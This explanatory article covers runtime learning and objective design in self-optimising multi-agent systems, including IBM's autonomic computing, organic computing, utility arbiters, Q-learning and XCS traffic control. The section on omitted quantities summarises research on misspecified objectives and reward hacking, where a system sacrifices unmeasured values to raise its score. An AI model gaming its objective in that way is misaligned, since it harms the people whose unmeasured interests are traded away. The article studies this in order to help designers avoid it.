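# Runtime learning with objective functions in self-optimising multi-agent systems

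## What self-optimising agents do while a system is running

A self-optimising multi-agent system is a set of devices or programs that each adjust their own behaviour during operation to score better on some objective. Examples include traffic signals that retime themselves as queues build up and servers that allocate jobs among themselves. Each device or program is an agent, meaning it observes part of its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Usually no agent sees the whole system. Runtime is the period when the system is operating, as opposed to design time, when engineers can still plan, simulate and test before anyone depends on the result.

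### Why decisions moved to runtime

Two research programmes, one American and one German, argued for leaving more decisions to the running system. The American one came from IBM, whose head of research, Paul Horn, introduced the idea of "autonomic computing" in a keynote speech in March 2001. That October IBM published a manifesto on what it called a looming crisis of software complexity. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out the full argument. Large programs ran to tens of millions of lines of code. A database might have hundreds of parameters to tune, few people knew how to tune them, and retuning one large subsystem could disrupt the rest of the system. As systems became more interconnected, their architects could no longer foresee how the components would interact, so those interactions had to be handled at runtime, when events moved too fast for human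 administrators.

IBM proposed autonomic computing, in which systems manage themselves according to high-level objectives set by administrators. The name refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. Self-management includes configuring new components, repairing faults and defending against attacks. It also includes self-optimisation, in which components keep looking for better settings by monitoring, experimenting with and tuning their own parameters. Kephart and Chess expected software to take over gradually, first collecting information for administrators, then suggesting actions, and finally making lower-level decisions itself.

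The German programme, organic computing, took its name from a workshop on the future of computer engineering in November 2002, and the German Research Foundation funded it as a priority programme from 2005 to 2011. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, give its motto as "Move design-time decisions into runtime!" Their reasoning, which is close to IBM's, is that designers cannot anticipate everything the system will meet. IBM began with data centres and the burden of administering them, whereas organic computing deals with technical systems of all kinds that have sensors and actuators, and its declared aim is robustness. Tomforde and colleagues claim that an organic system returns more quickly to acceptable performance after a disturbance, but they call it a misconception that organic systems generally perform better than conventional ones. They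 also do not want complete autonomy, since a human user must still be able to step in.

Both lines of work continue. The main conferences on autonomic computing and on self-adaptive and self-organising systems merged in 2020 to form ACSOS, according to its *Call for Papers* for the 2025 meeting in Tokyo. ARCS, a conference on computer architecture, had a special track on organic computing in 2026, based on the old premise that engineers can only partly anticipate runtime conditions.

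### A cluster whose nodes can decline work

*Solving DCOPs in Self-optimising Multi-Agent Systems by Extending the Local Objective Functions*, by Niemann and Müller-Schloer, describes a problem that can arise in a computer cluster. The most powerful node generally has to accept more work than the others to reduce the cluster's overall workload. If it considers only its own load, it will decline every request.

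Suppose, for example, that a cluster has three nodes. Node A can finish ten jobs a minute, nodes B and C can finish two each, and twelve new jobs arrive every minute. Each node is an agent. Its *state* is its situation at a given moment, such as the number of jobs in its queue and the size of the job on offer. Its *actions* are to accept or decline the job. Its *configuration* is the group of settings it can choose for itself, such as the queue length at which it starts to decline jobs. After acting, the node receives a *reward*, a number from which it learns how good the action was.

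The reward comes from an *objective function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number to maximise or, when the number is a cost, to minimise. Each agent uses a *local objective* to choose its own actions. In this example, it is the number of jobs in the node's own queue, which the agent tries to minimise, so a queue of five jobs yields a reward of minus five. The operator uses a *global objective* to judge the whole cluster. Here, it is the number of unfinished jobs anywhere, including those that no node has accepted.

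If node A declines every job, its queue stays empty and it gets the best possible local score. Nodes B and C, working at full capacity, together finish four jobs a minute, and the backlog grows by eight. But B and C have the same local objective as A, so they also do best by declining every job. All three nodes then have perfect local scores, and each is correctly optimising the objective its designer gave it, but the cluster finishes nothing and the backlog grows by twelve jobs a minute. The cluster could have kept up if A had accepted ten jobs a minute and B and C one each, but every node would have had a worse local score, with A's the worst.

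Niemann and Müller-Schloer write *xᵢ* for the choice of agent *i* and *x* = (*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) for the combination of all agents' choices. Agent *i* looks for the *xᵢ* that minimises its local objective *fᵢ*, while the system needs the *x* that minimises the global objective *F*. Niemann and Müller-Schloer assume that the local and global objectives share a common goal, and in their examples *F* is the sum of all the *fᵢ*. The invented cluster violates that assumption. When every node declines the jobs it is offered, the three queue lengths add up to zero because declined jobs appear in no queue, but the operator's count of unfinished jobs keeps rising. A poorly chosen local objective is only one of several reasons why good local choices can produce a bad result for the whole system.

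### Once round the loop

While the system runs, each agent repeats a cycle of observing, choosing, acting, measuring and updating. For example, node A observes that it has three jobs in its queue and a fourth on offer. It compares its current estimates of how well accepting and declining turn out in such a state. It usually picks the option with the better estimate, but occasionally tries the other to learn its value, which is called exploration. If it accepts, it then measures four jobs in the queue, receives a reward of minus four and updates its estimate for accepting. Declining would have brought a reward of minus three, so over repeated rounds the estimates shift in favour of declining, and node A learns to stay idle even though it is the most powerful machine in the cluster.

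The last step separates learning from control. A thermostat also observes, chooses and acts, but its rule does not change over time.

Engineers usually divide the cycle slightly differently. Kephart and Chess split each component of an autonomic system into a managed element, such as the server that does the work, and an autonomic manager. The manager monitors the element, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it, using a store of knowledge. This is usually abbreviated to MAPE-K. Analysis and planning together make up the "choose" step, and an agent that learns writes its updates into the knowledge store. Organic computing divides the manager into an observer and a controller. *Comparison of Self-Aware and Organic Computing Systems* (2018) explains that the observer turns the current state into a description of the situation, which the controller uses to make decisions. The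 controller also adjusts what the observer looks for as goals change.

So far, newer technology has been used within this loop and has not replaced it. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a research roadmap, still groups the literature by MAPE-K function. In *Autonomic Microservice Management via Agentic AI and MAPE-K Integration* (2025), AI agents act as the manager, and the managed system is an application made of many small services.

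How often an agent should update is less settled. In *On Learning in Collective Self-adaptive Systems*, D'Angelo, Gerasimou and colleagues (2019) surveyed 52 studies of systems in which agents learn. The agents revised what they had learned at regular intervals in 14 studies, and after an event such as an action, a decision or a message in 13. In others, they waited until they had completed a task or reached some threshold. In most of the studies (33 of 52), the agents began with no knowledge, which is a drawback in a system already in service because their first choices are little better than random.

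A system with many agents also has many loops, which interfere with one another. Kephart and Chess point out that an agent's environment consists largely of other agents, which are also adapting. Conditions can therefore change for an agent even when nothing outside the system has changed.

### Reaching a good solution and keeping it

Niemann and Müller-Schloer distinguish between reaching an optimal solution and maintaining it. The system may have to search a large part of all possible combinations to reach one, but once it has a good solution, it only has to adjust it when the problem changes a little.

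Testing every combination of settings takes much longer than adjusting one that already works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the three nodes can choose among ten queue lengths at which to start declining jobs. That gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, and trying each for one minute takes nearly 17 hours. With six nodes there are a million combinations, and the search takes almost two years. If the cluster already has a good combination and the mix of jobs drifts slightly, it can instead try moving one node's setting a step up or down, which takes at most six trials for three nodes and twelve for six. These small steps will not always find the best combination, but they will often find a good enough one within minutes.

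After a large change, such as node A failing or the workload doubling overnight, the old solution may be useless even as a starting point, and the system then has to search from scratch. Niemann and Müller-Schloer regard this kind of search at runtime as the most critical part of the process.

Search speed is critical at runtime. An engineer can let a design-time simulation run for a week without keeping anyone waiting, but at runtime jobs keep arriving while the agents search, and every poor trial on the live system delays somebody's work. The answer can also come too late. If a cluster's load rises and falls with the working day, a 17-hour search is useless because the load it was tuning for has gone by the time it finishes. This is why Tomforde and colleagues prefer the term "self-improving" to "self-optimising", since a system that acts in real time with limited knowledge often has to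 settle for a good-enough solution. Operators should therefore care as much about how long the system takes to reach its final configuration, and how badly it performs on the way, as about the quality of that configuration.

### How such systems differ

D'Angelo and colleagues explain why designers often cannot rely on a single controller that monitors every queue, although one would spare the cluster much of this trouble. The controller would need a complete and consistent view of the system, and would have to process it and send out decisions in time. Everyone would have to trust it, it would scale poorly, and if it failed, the whole system would be left without control. So designers give each component its own loop, and must then decide how independent the components should be and what information they should have.

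The survey grew out of a working group at an August 2018 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The group observed that researchers were designing learning for such systems case by case, with little guidance on what had worked elsewhere. Gerasimou, Vogel and Diaconescu (2019), in *Software Engineering for Intelligent and Autonomous Systems (SEfIAS)*, report that the group settled on three dimensions: autonomy, observability and selfishness. In the published survey, observability became "knowledge access" and selfishness became "behaviour".

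A node is autonomous if its decision to decline a job is final, and less autonomous if a dispatcher can overrule it. Knowledge access is how much an agent can learn from its peers. At one extreme, node A can only watch B and C decline jobs; at the other, it can read their queues and everything they have learned. An agent's behaviour is called "selfish" in this literature if it maximises its own score and "altruistic" if it maximises the system's, though neither word implies a motive.

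| Dimension | Number of studies, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Full: 46. Restricted: 6 |
| Knowledge access | No exchange: 18. With neighbours: 16. Complete: 8. Selected items only: 7. Adjustable: 3 |
| Behaviour | Selfish: 24. Selfish but collaborating: 9. Altruistic: 7. Altruistic and collaborating: 7. Altruistic towards neighbours only: 3. Both selfish and altruistic versions: 2 |

The dimensions matter most in combination. If node A has full information about the other queues but keeps its selfish objective, it will go on declining, because its score doesn't depend on that information. It also needs more than an altruistic objective, since it cannot measure how well it is doing against that objective with information about only its own queue. D'Angelo and colleagues give a road-traffic example of the first case, in which self-driving cars share their destinations and speeds but each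 still pursues its own goals.

A selfish objective does not always do harm, however. In several of the studies, each agent learned its own task without representing the others as partners, and cooperation emerged across the system because the designers had set up the tasks that way. But most of the studies assumed that all agents follow the same goals. D'Angelo and colleagues consider this a serious limit on real-world use, since an open network may contain agents that nobody can trust or control.

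The counts call for some caution because the survey included only systems without a central learning process, which its authors concede partly explains why nearly all the agents were fully autonomous. It also left out the main machine-learning conferences, and the search dates from October 2018. The table fairly represents what researchers in autonomic and multi-agent computing had built by then, but it is weak evidence of what operators run today.

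The designer first writes the local and global objectives and decides how they may change during operation. Each agent then needs a way to learn which action to take without disrupting the live system. If the system as a whole still performs badly, the designer has to work out why, and which agents affect one another. It may help to let neighbouring agents share costs and coordinate their changes, or to reward each agent for its contribution to the whole. Someone then has to test whether the whole system has improved.

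## Writing the objective and changing it during operation

The nodes in the invented cluster learned to decline every job because their local objective counted only the jobs in their own queues. A better learning method would only have made them learn this sooner. Before learning starts, the designer has to decide what to measure, how to put the measurements on one scale, how much weight to give each, and which limits must hold regardless of gains elsewhere.

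### Turning goals into one number

*Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems* (Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues at IBM, 2004) describes how an operator can guide a system with action rules, goals or objective functions. An action rule prescribes what to do in a given situation, such as adding a server when a queue passes fifty jobs, and whoever writes it must know the system in detail. A goal specifies a result, such as a response time below 30 milliseconds, and the system finds the actions to reach it. But a goal only separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones, so the system has no reason to improve on 29 milliseconds. An objective function scores every result, so the system can look for the best one it can reach.

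Measurements need a common unit before they can be added. Suppose the cluster's operator wants short waits and a low electricity bill, and she prices a minute of waiting at 10 cents and a kilowatt-hour at 30 cents. A configuration then costs 10 × minutes + 30 × kilowatt-hours, and saving one kilowatt-hour justifies up to three extra minutes of waiting. The weights 10 and 30 convert minutes and kilowatt-hours to cents, so they depend on the units of measurement. If an engineer later records waiting in seconds and leaves the weight at 10, the same wait counts sixty times as much.

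Money is the most common scale in this literature, but Walsh and colleagues concede that people often struggle to say what each part of a large system is worth to them.

### Trade-offs that a weighted sum hides

A weighted total hides the individual scores behind it, and it can exclude a balanced configuration whatever the weights. In an invented example, three configurations are scored from 0 to 100 for speed and for energy saving. "Sprint" scores 100 and 0, "Saver" scores 0 and 100, and "Steady" scores 45 on both. With equal weights, Sprint and Saver each total 50 and Steady totals 45. Shifting the weights raises the total of either Sprint or Saver and leaves Steady at 45, so Steady is never selected, although neither of the others beats it on both measures. If Steady scored 60 on both, it would have the highest total whenever the weight on speed was between 0.4 and 0.6.

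*ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a tool for interactive optimisation, calls options like the first version of Steady "unsupported". No other option is better in one respect without being worse in another, yet a weighted sum misses them. They can occur when the options are discrete, as an agent's settings often are, or when the trade-off curve is non-convex. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to produce extreme solutions, which is a problem for a designer who does not know the shape of the curve in advance.

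A hard limit can select Steady. If the operator requires a speed of at least 40 and asks for the most energy saving within that limit, Saver is excluded and Steady saves more energy than Sprint. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should use limits for any requirement that is not negotiable. They write about training neural networks, but their reasons apply more widely. A weight sets only how much of one goal to trade for another, so nobody can tell beforehand which weight will produce the level they need. In one example, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a weight that came within one percentage point of that target, without overshooting, took seven complete training runs. On a live system, each of those trials would have affected users. Lowering a weight also relaxes a requirement, which can be mistaken for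 routine tuning, whereas anyone can check a stated limit.

One method they illustrate keeps the weighted sum but lets the weight adjust itself:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − ε))

Here *g* is the measured quantity, ε is the most the operator allows, λ is the weight on *g* and η is a small step size. The weight rises while *g* exceeds ε and falls while *g* is below it. The operator only has to state ε. But because the weight rises only after a breach, a limit that the system must never cross, even briefly, needs a separate check that blocks any action that would cross it. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that weights suit quantities that are matters of degree.

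### Quantities left out of the objective

An objective gives zero weight to any quantity it omits, so a system will give up any amount of that quantity for the smallest gain in one the objective includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for a model in which people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the objective includes only some of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to improve an included one and score higher, so it would not yet have finished optimising.

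Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. If no attribute can go below zero, the best mix is 5 of each, which gives a true value of 20. Suppose the designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective because well-being is hard to measure. The system then raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the others to zero. Its score on the objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true value falls from 20 to 14.1. The loss from omitting an attribute depends on how far that attribute can fall, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that its minimum is not always a bad outcome.

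An objective function that measures everything that matters can still produce bad results if its weights are wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), an agent running a restaurant has accurate figures for both meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some weightings, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Rough weights can be harmless, though, if they don't reverse the order of any two options. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a cleaning robot whose objective gives 1 for each room cleaned, although the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. This objective never reverses a true preference between two sets of rooms. It would if the kitchen were worth 3, because the attic and bedroom together would score 2 and the kitchen only 1, even though the kitchen would be worth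 more than their combined 2.5. A designer can therefore test a simplified objective by looking for two outcomes that it ranks in the wrong order.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that an overseer can secure steady improvement by repeatedly replacing the objective with one built on whatever currently matters most. The result holds if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the overseer to keep up.

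### IBM's arbiter

A data centre that hosts several applications has to compare objectives that measure quite different things. Walsh and colleagues split the task between two levels. At the lower level, each application has a manager with its own objective, *U*(*S*, *D*), which gives the value of service level *S* under demand *D*. The manager also has a model that predicts the service level from the settings *C*, the number of servers *R* and the demand. It uses them to work out the best value it could get from each possible number of servers, given a forecast *D′* of demand:

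*Û*(*R*) = max over *C* of *U*(*S*(*C*, *R*, *D′*), *D′*)

The manager sends these values to an arbiter at the upper level, which divides the available servers to maximise the sum of all the *Û* values. The arbiter needs no information about how any application works, so operators can add or remove applications without rebuilding it. Managers adjust settings within seconds, while the arbiter works over minutes because moving a server between applications takes time.

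Suppose, with invented numbers, that two applications share five servers and each needs at least one. With one, two, three or four servers, application A gains 40, 70, 85 or 90 respectively, and application B gains 60, 80, 90 or 95.

| Servers for A | Servers for B | Gain to A | Gain to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| 2 | 3 | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| 3 | 2 | 85 | 80 | 165 |
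| 4 | 1 | 90 | 60 | 150 |

The best split gives three servers to A and two to B. Each application gains from every extra server up to the fourth, so if each requested the number that suited it best, they would request eight in total. Those requests would not show that a fourth server is worth only 5 to A while a second is worth 20 to B, but the reported values do. The values also show how much a hard limit would reduce the total. If B's contract guaranteed it three servers, the total would fall from 165 to 160.

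This depends on the applications using a common scale, which the IBM design assumes. If A reported its gains in a unit a tenth as large (400, 700, 850 and 900), the arbiter would give it four servers even though neither application had changed, because 900 + 60 is more than 850 + 80.

Computing a full list of values can take a lot of computation, since each entry may need its own optimisation and simulation. Several of the same researchers therefore designed an arbiter that requests only a few values at a time (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2003, *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation*). They assume that more servers never make an application worse off. If the arbiter has learned that A gains 70 from two servers and 90 from four, the gain from three must lie between those figures. Giving A three servers and B two is then worth between 150 and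 170, while giving A two and B three is worth exactly 160. Either choice could fall short of the best by up to 10. The arbiter picks the division whose worst possible shortfall is smallest, a criterion known as minimax regret, and requests more values if that shortfall is too large. In sample runs with three and four applications, the worst possible shortfall shrank roughly exponentially with the number of requests. However, the values go out of date as demand changes, and the arbiter has to request them again.

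Walsh and colleagues tested the full design on a Linux cluster with three servers and two applications. One application simulated an electronic trading site, and its utility depended on response time. The other ran batch jobs, and its utility depended on how many servers it had. In light traffic, the trading site needed one server and the batch jobs got two. As traffic rose, servers moved to the trading site. At the peak, even three servers could not make the site fast enough to provide any utility, so the arbiter gave all three to the batch jobs and returned them once traffic eased. Maximising total utility can therefore leave an application with no servers when it is busiest. An operator who finds that unacceptable has to build that preference into the objective or set a limit.

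Later in the run, the team changed the trading site's objective so that its value dropped at a response time of about 40 milliseconds instead of 30. The manager recalculated its values and determined that the site needed fewer servers. It did not have to relearn anything, because its model of how the machines behaved was as accurate as before. The evidence is one run of under ten minutes, described as typical. The model came from measurements made beforehand, a method that the paper calls infeasible for larger systems.

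### When the goal changes and the learned values do not

That run contained two kinds of change, and organic computing has a separate name for the ability to handle each. *Flexibility in Organic Systems* (Becker, Hähner and Tomforde, 2012) calls a system robust if it still behaves acceptably when conditions change, as when traffic surges or a component breaks. It calls a system flexible if it can cope when the criteria for judging it change, as when the operator moves the response-time target. *Architectural Stability Reasoning using Self-Awareness Principles* (Salama, Bahsoon and Buyya, 2019) instead uses "stability" for recovery from either kind of change. The distinction is useful because a system can be robust without being flexible, and Becker and colleagues observed that most research had dealt only with robustness.

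Flexibility is hard for an agent that learns values directly from rewards. Their test system tuned a protocol for broadcasting messages in a mobile ad-hoc network, where devices relay messages to one another without fixed infrastructure. It stored rules, each of which paired a situation (where the neighbouring devices were) with a configuration of the protocol's eight parameters, and rated each rule by the reward it tended to bring. (How the system learns such ratings is a matter for the next section.) The objective was:

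*f* = α × delivery ratio + (1 − α) × inverse overhead

The delivery ratio is the share of intended messages that arrive. Inverse overhead is the number of messages that devices set out to send divided by the number of transmissions made, so a higher figure means less waste. The operator changes the goal by changing α.

Suppose one rule achieves a delivery ratio of 0.6 and an inverse overhead of 0.1, and another achieves 0.4 and 0.3. At α = 0.9 their ratings are 0.55 and 0.39, so the first rule is better. If α then changes to 0.1, the ratings should be 0.15 and 0.31, making the second rule better, but the stored ratings are still 0.55 and 0.39. The system keeps choosing the first rule until new rewards overwrite them, and it may take a long time to learn that the second rule is now better because it seldom tries it.

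Becker and colleagues compared three ways of keeping what the system had learned. The first kept a separate set of rules for each goal and switched between sets. The second kept one set but gave every rule a rating for each goal, and updated all these ratings after each action. The third rated each rule once, against a single merged goal that rewarded a high average across all values of α and penalised the gap between the best and worst.

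The simulation covered 26 hours. For the first eight hours, α was 0.5 while the system built up its rules. α then rose to 0.9 and fell to 0.1 over nine two-hour steps.

| Method | Delivery ratio | Inverse overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol's default settings | 0.4006 | 0.1772 |
| Separate rule sets | 0.4509 (+12.6%) | 0.1923 (+8.5%) |
| Several ratings per rule | 0.4495 (+12.2%) | 0.1928 (+8.8%) |
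| One merged goal | 0.4438 (+10.8%) | 0.1921 (+8.4%) |

The merged goal did worst on both measures. A rule's merged rating is the same whatever α is, so the system cannot use it to identify which rule suits the current goal. Becker and colleagues found that it favoured rules that beat the default settings for every goal but were best for none. The formula may also have contributed to the poor results. If the nine values of α count equally and the delivery ratio is the larger of the two measures, as it was on average, the merged rating is 1.3 × inverse overhead − 0.3 × delivery ratio. A rule that delivered more messages with the same overhead would then have scored lower. That fits the low delivery ratio, but not the slightly lower inverse overhead.

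The paper reports no repeated runs, random seeds or measure of spread. The improvement of about 0.05 in delivery ratio over the default settings is large compared with the differences between the methods. However, the 0.0014 difference between the two best methods could easily be chance, and even the merged goal's 0.0071 deficit is uncertain. Giving each rule several ratings did have a practical advantage, because the system needed fewer rules when experience gained under one goal remained available for the others.

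The averages also don't show whether the system did what the operator asked. Delivery should have been highest at α = 0.9, and the system should have traded delivery for lower overhead as α fell. Becker and colleagues plotted both measures over time but did not quantify how closely they followed α.

### Recent work on changing objectives

*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that take the weights as an input. During training, the agent receives a new random set of weights for each episode and learns to act accordingly, so an operator can later change the weights without retraining it. The standard measures in this field assess the range of results an agent can produce, so an agent could score well on them while ignoring the weights. The paper proposes measuring controllability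 by running the agent under many weightings and calculating, for each objective, the rank correlation between its weight and the result. A correlation near one means that raising a weight reliably improves the corresponding result.

Agents trained on varying weights can adapt when the weights change during operation. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025), experimenters switched a humanoid robot's weights twice in each trial, changing how closely it kept to a commanded speed, and the robot moved between behaviours without losing stability. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) asserts that weighted-sum methods assume fixed objectives and break when the weights shift during operation, which is too sweeping for such agents. However, the robot had trained with the objectives that were reweighted, and reweighting cannot add a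 quantity that the designers had never measured.

Some newer systems choose their own weights. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that carries loose, stacked loads. A second learned component adjusts the weights of the robot's objectives as it walks. To prevent unstable switching, this component updates the weights less often than the robot updates its movements, and its training penalises abrupt changes. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent in a group has its own weights and recalculates them at every step from local information. This makes it harder for an operator to know what each agent is pursuing at any moment.

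Objectives can also appear and disappear while a system runs. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, simulate a robot that feeds cats in a shelter, where each cat is a separate objective that expires if the robot arrives too late. Each cat has its own policy, a learned rule for choosing actions, and the policies bid for control of the robot every few steps. A charge proportional to the bid discourages exaggerated bids. When a cat appears, the system adds another copy of the same policy without retraining. Over ten training runs, the better version of this system scored an average of 72.5 (cats fed minus requests expired), while a single policy trained on all the cats never averaged above zero. Policies trained with eight cats also worked well with fourteen.

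The highest single bid wins the auction, so the robot may cross the shelter for one urgent cat and neglect a group in the opposite corner that is worth more in total. IBM's arbiter avoids this problem by adding up the values. The tests also used only objectives of the same type, which made the bids easy to compare.

Two other papers consider where revised preferences should come from. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) investigates having a language model judge between competing goals for traffic signals, which would let an operator steer the system in words. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, 2026) proposes that systems keep asking the people they affect about their preferences and negotiate when those preferences conflict, but only within fixed legal and safety limits. Under this proposal, the weights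 may change as often as people's preferences do.

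## Learning which action to take without disrupting the live system

An objective function scores an outcome after it has happened. To choose well, an agent needs to estimate beforehand how well each option will turn out. It can do this by trying the options, by calculating the estimates from a model, or by studying records of what another controller did. Poor trials on a live system harm its users, so much of the engineering goes into deciding where to run the trials.

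### Q-learning

One of the simplest learning methods, Q-learning, keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. The cell *Q*(*s*, *a*) holds an estimate of the total reward that follows if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and chooses well from then on. The estimate includes later rewards because an action affects what the agent can do next. For example, a server that accepts a ten-minute job earns the reward for it, but may have to decline better jobs until it finishes.

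The agent finds the row for its current state and usually picks the action with the highest value. It acts, receives a reward *r*, observes the new state *s′* and updates the one cell it used:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max over *a′* of *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate.

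Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward is 8 and the best action in the new state has a value of 12. With a discount factor of 0.6, the experience is worth 8 + 0.6 × 12 = 15.2, which is 5.2 more than the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.3, the estimate rises by 0.3 × 5.2 = 1.56, to 11.56. A learning rate of 1 would raise it to 15.2 and discard everything the agent had already learned about that action, which is unwise if rewards fluctuate.

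### What exploration costs

An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value may never retry a good action that went badly the first time, because its estimate for that action stays low. The usual remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε, such as 0.1.

In a hypothetical example, a road junction has five signal plans. The best causes an average delay of 20 seconds per vehicle, and each of the others causes 45. If the junction picks a plan at random one time in ten and otherwise uses the best, it runs a poor plan 8% of the time, and the average delay rises by 0.08 × 25 = 2 seconds, or 10%. The actual increase would be larger, because the queue from a poor plan is still there when the next plan starts. This leftover queue also makes the next plan look worse than it is.

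Real junctions have far more than five plans. Prothmann (2011), in *Organic Traffic Control*, puts the number in the thousands and warns that trying random ones at a live junction would drastically increase delays in the vast majority of cases. The table would also be enormous. One of the junctions he studied has ten signal groups, each a set of lights that serves particular traffic streams. Sorting the traffic flow for each group into just ten bands would give ten billion rows, and the traffic conditions at the junction could never match more than a tiny fraction of them.

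### XCS

A learner can avoid such a table by storing rules that each cover many states. Organic computing has mostly used XCS, a rule-based learner that Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995. *XCS for Self-awareness in Autonomous Computing Systems* (Hansmeier, 2023) describes what each rule contains. The *condition* defines the situations the rule applies to, and the *action* is what to do in them. The *prediction* is the reward the rule predicts, the *error* is how far that prediction is typically off, and the *fitness* reflects how accurate the rule is compared with other rules for the same situations and action.

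XCS collects all the rules whose conditions match the current situation. These may have different actions, so XCS averages the predictions for each action, weighted by fitness. Suppose two matching rules are for a long green phase, one predicting 80 with a fitness of 0.9 and the other 40 with a fitness of 0.1. Two more are for a short green phase, one predicting 90 with a fitness of 0.2 and the other 50 with a fitness of 0.6.

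- Long green: (80 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 76
- Short green: (90 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.6) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 60

XCS chooses the long green phase. Unweighted averages of 60 and 70 would have favoured the short phase, because the unreliable prediction of 90 would have counted as much as any other.

After acting, XCS updates only the rules that proposed the chosen action. It moves their predictions towards the observed reward, much as Q-learning updates a Q-value. If the action also affects later situations, XCS adds the discounted best value of the next situation to the reward, as Q-learning does. It then updates each rule's error and fitness. With the default settings Hansmeier lists, a rule has an accuracy of 1 while its error stays under a threshold. Just above the threshold its accuracy is 0.1, and at twice the threshold it is about 0.003. Fitness moves towards the rule's share of the total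 accuracy among the rules it was updated with. A rule that reliably predicts a bad result therefore has high fitness, which helps the system avoid that action.

XCS also has to create rules. If the matching rules represent too few actions, it makes a new rule that pairs a random action with a condition that fits the situation. It also breeds rules with a genetic algorithm, which copies two fit rules, recombines their conditions and makes random changes. XCS evaluates both kinds of new rule by using them.

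In Hansmeier's case study of controlling a processor's speed, XCS consistently outperformed tabular Q-learning, but he notes that engineers have rarely used XCS in real applications. Richter (2009) adds in *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems* that the number of learning cycles XCS needs depends largely on the task's complexity.

Hansmeier makes the trials safer by adding hand-written "forbidden" rules, which block actions that would violate a safety requirement. In his tests, XCS found solutions sooner with these rules than with a separate safety filter, and it needed fewer rules and less computation. But engineers can only forbid what they can describe in advance. The rules would still allow a signal plan that causes a long queue but violates no safety requirement.

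### Testing new rules in a simulator

Prothmann considered having the junction learn everything before it went into service, but designers cannot foresee every traffic pattern. He compared traffic on a main road in Karlsruhe on two Sundays in June 2010. On one, Germany played England in the World Cup, and traffic fell drastically during the match, even though it was played in South Africa.

The organic computing design instead keeps learning at runtime but moves the trials into a simulator. Becker and colleagues, who used it to tune their network protocol, number its layers from 0 to 3. Layer 0 is the working system, such as a junction with its ordinary signal controller. Layer 1 is a restricted version of XCS that selects among existing rules and updates their ratings but cannot create new ones. Layer 2 creates new rules and tests them in a simulator. Layer 3 is the interface through which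 users set goals and neighbouring systems exchange information.

At one of Prothmann's junctions, detectors count vehicles. Layer 1 converts the counts from the last ten signal cycles into an hourly flow for each signal group and collects the rules that match these flows. Each rule proposes a signal plan, and Layer 1 always picks the plan with the best weighted prediction, never a random one. After the plan has run for at least two signal cycles, Layer 1 measures the average delay and updates the rules that proposed the plan.

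If no rule matches, Layer 2 searches for a plan with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies candidate plans and keeps those with the shortest simulated delays. Meanwhile, Layer 1 uses the best action it has, as Sommer explains in *Towards a decentralized intelligent traffic management system*. A traffic engineer sets limits on both layers. In Prothmann's experiments, the layers could change the length of each phase but not the order of the phases, and they had to respect minimum green times.

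The designer must also decide how wide a range of traffic each new rule should cover. In preliminary tests, rules covering a range of 40 vehicles per hour gave an average delay of 22.7 seconds but needed 85 searches. A range of 60 gave 23.0 seconds with 53 searches, and a range of 80 gave 23.7 seconds with 36. Prothmann chose a range of 60 vehicles per hour.

### Results at two Hamburg junctions

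Prothmann tested the design in simulations of two real junctions in Hamburg, using traffic recorded on a working day. He averaged the results of ten runs, each covering 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. on three days. The system began the first day with no rules. He compared it with the junctions' existing signal plans, which switched at set times of day.

At junction K7, which has three arms, the average delay fell by 15.4% on the first day, 16.1% on the second and 16.6% on the third. At K3, which has four arms and heavier traffic, it fell by about 20%. The system also needed fewer searches as it collected rules. At K7 the average number fell from 131 on the first day to 35 on the second and 29 on the third, and at K3 it fell from 145 to 50 and then 33.

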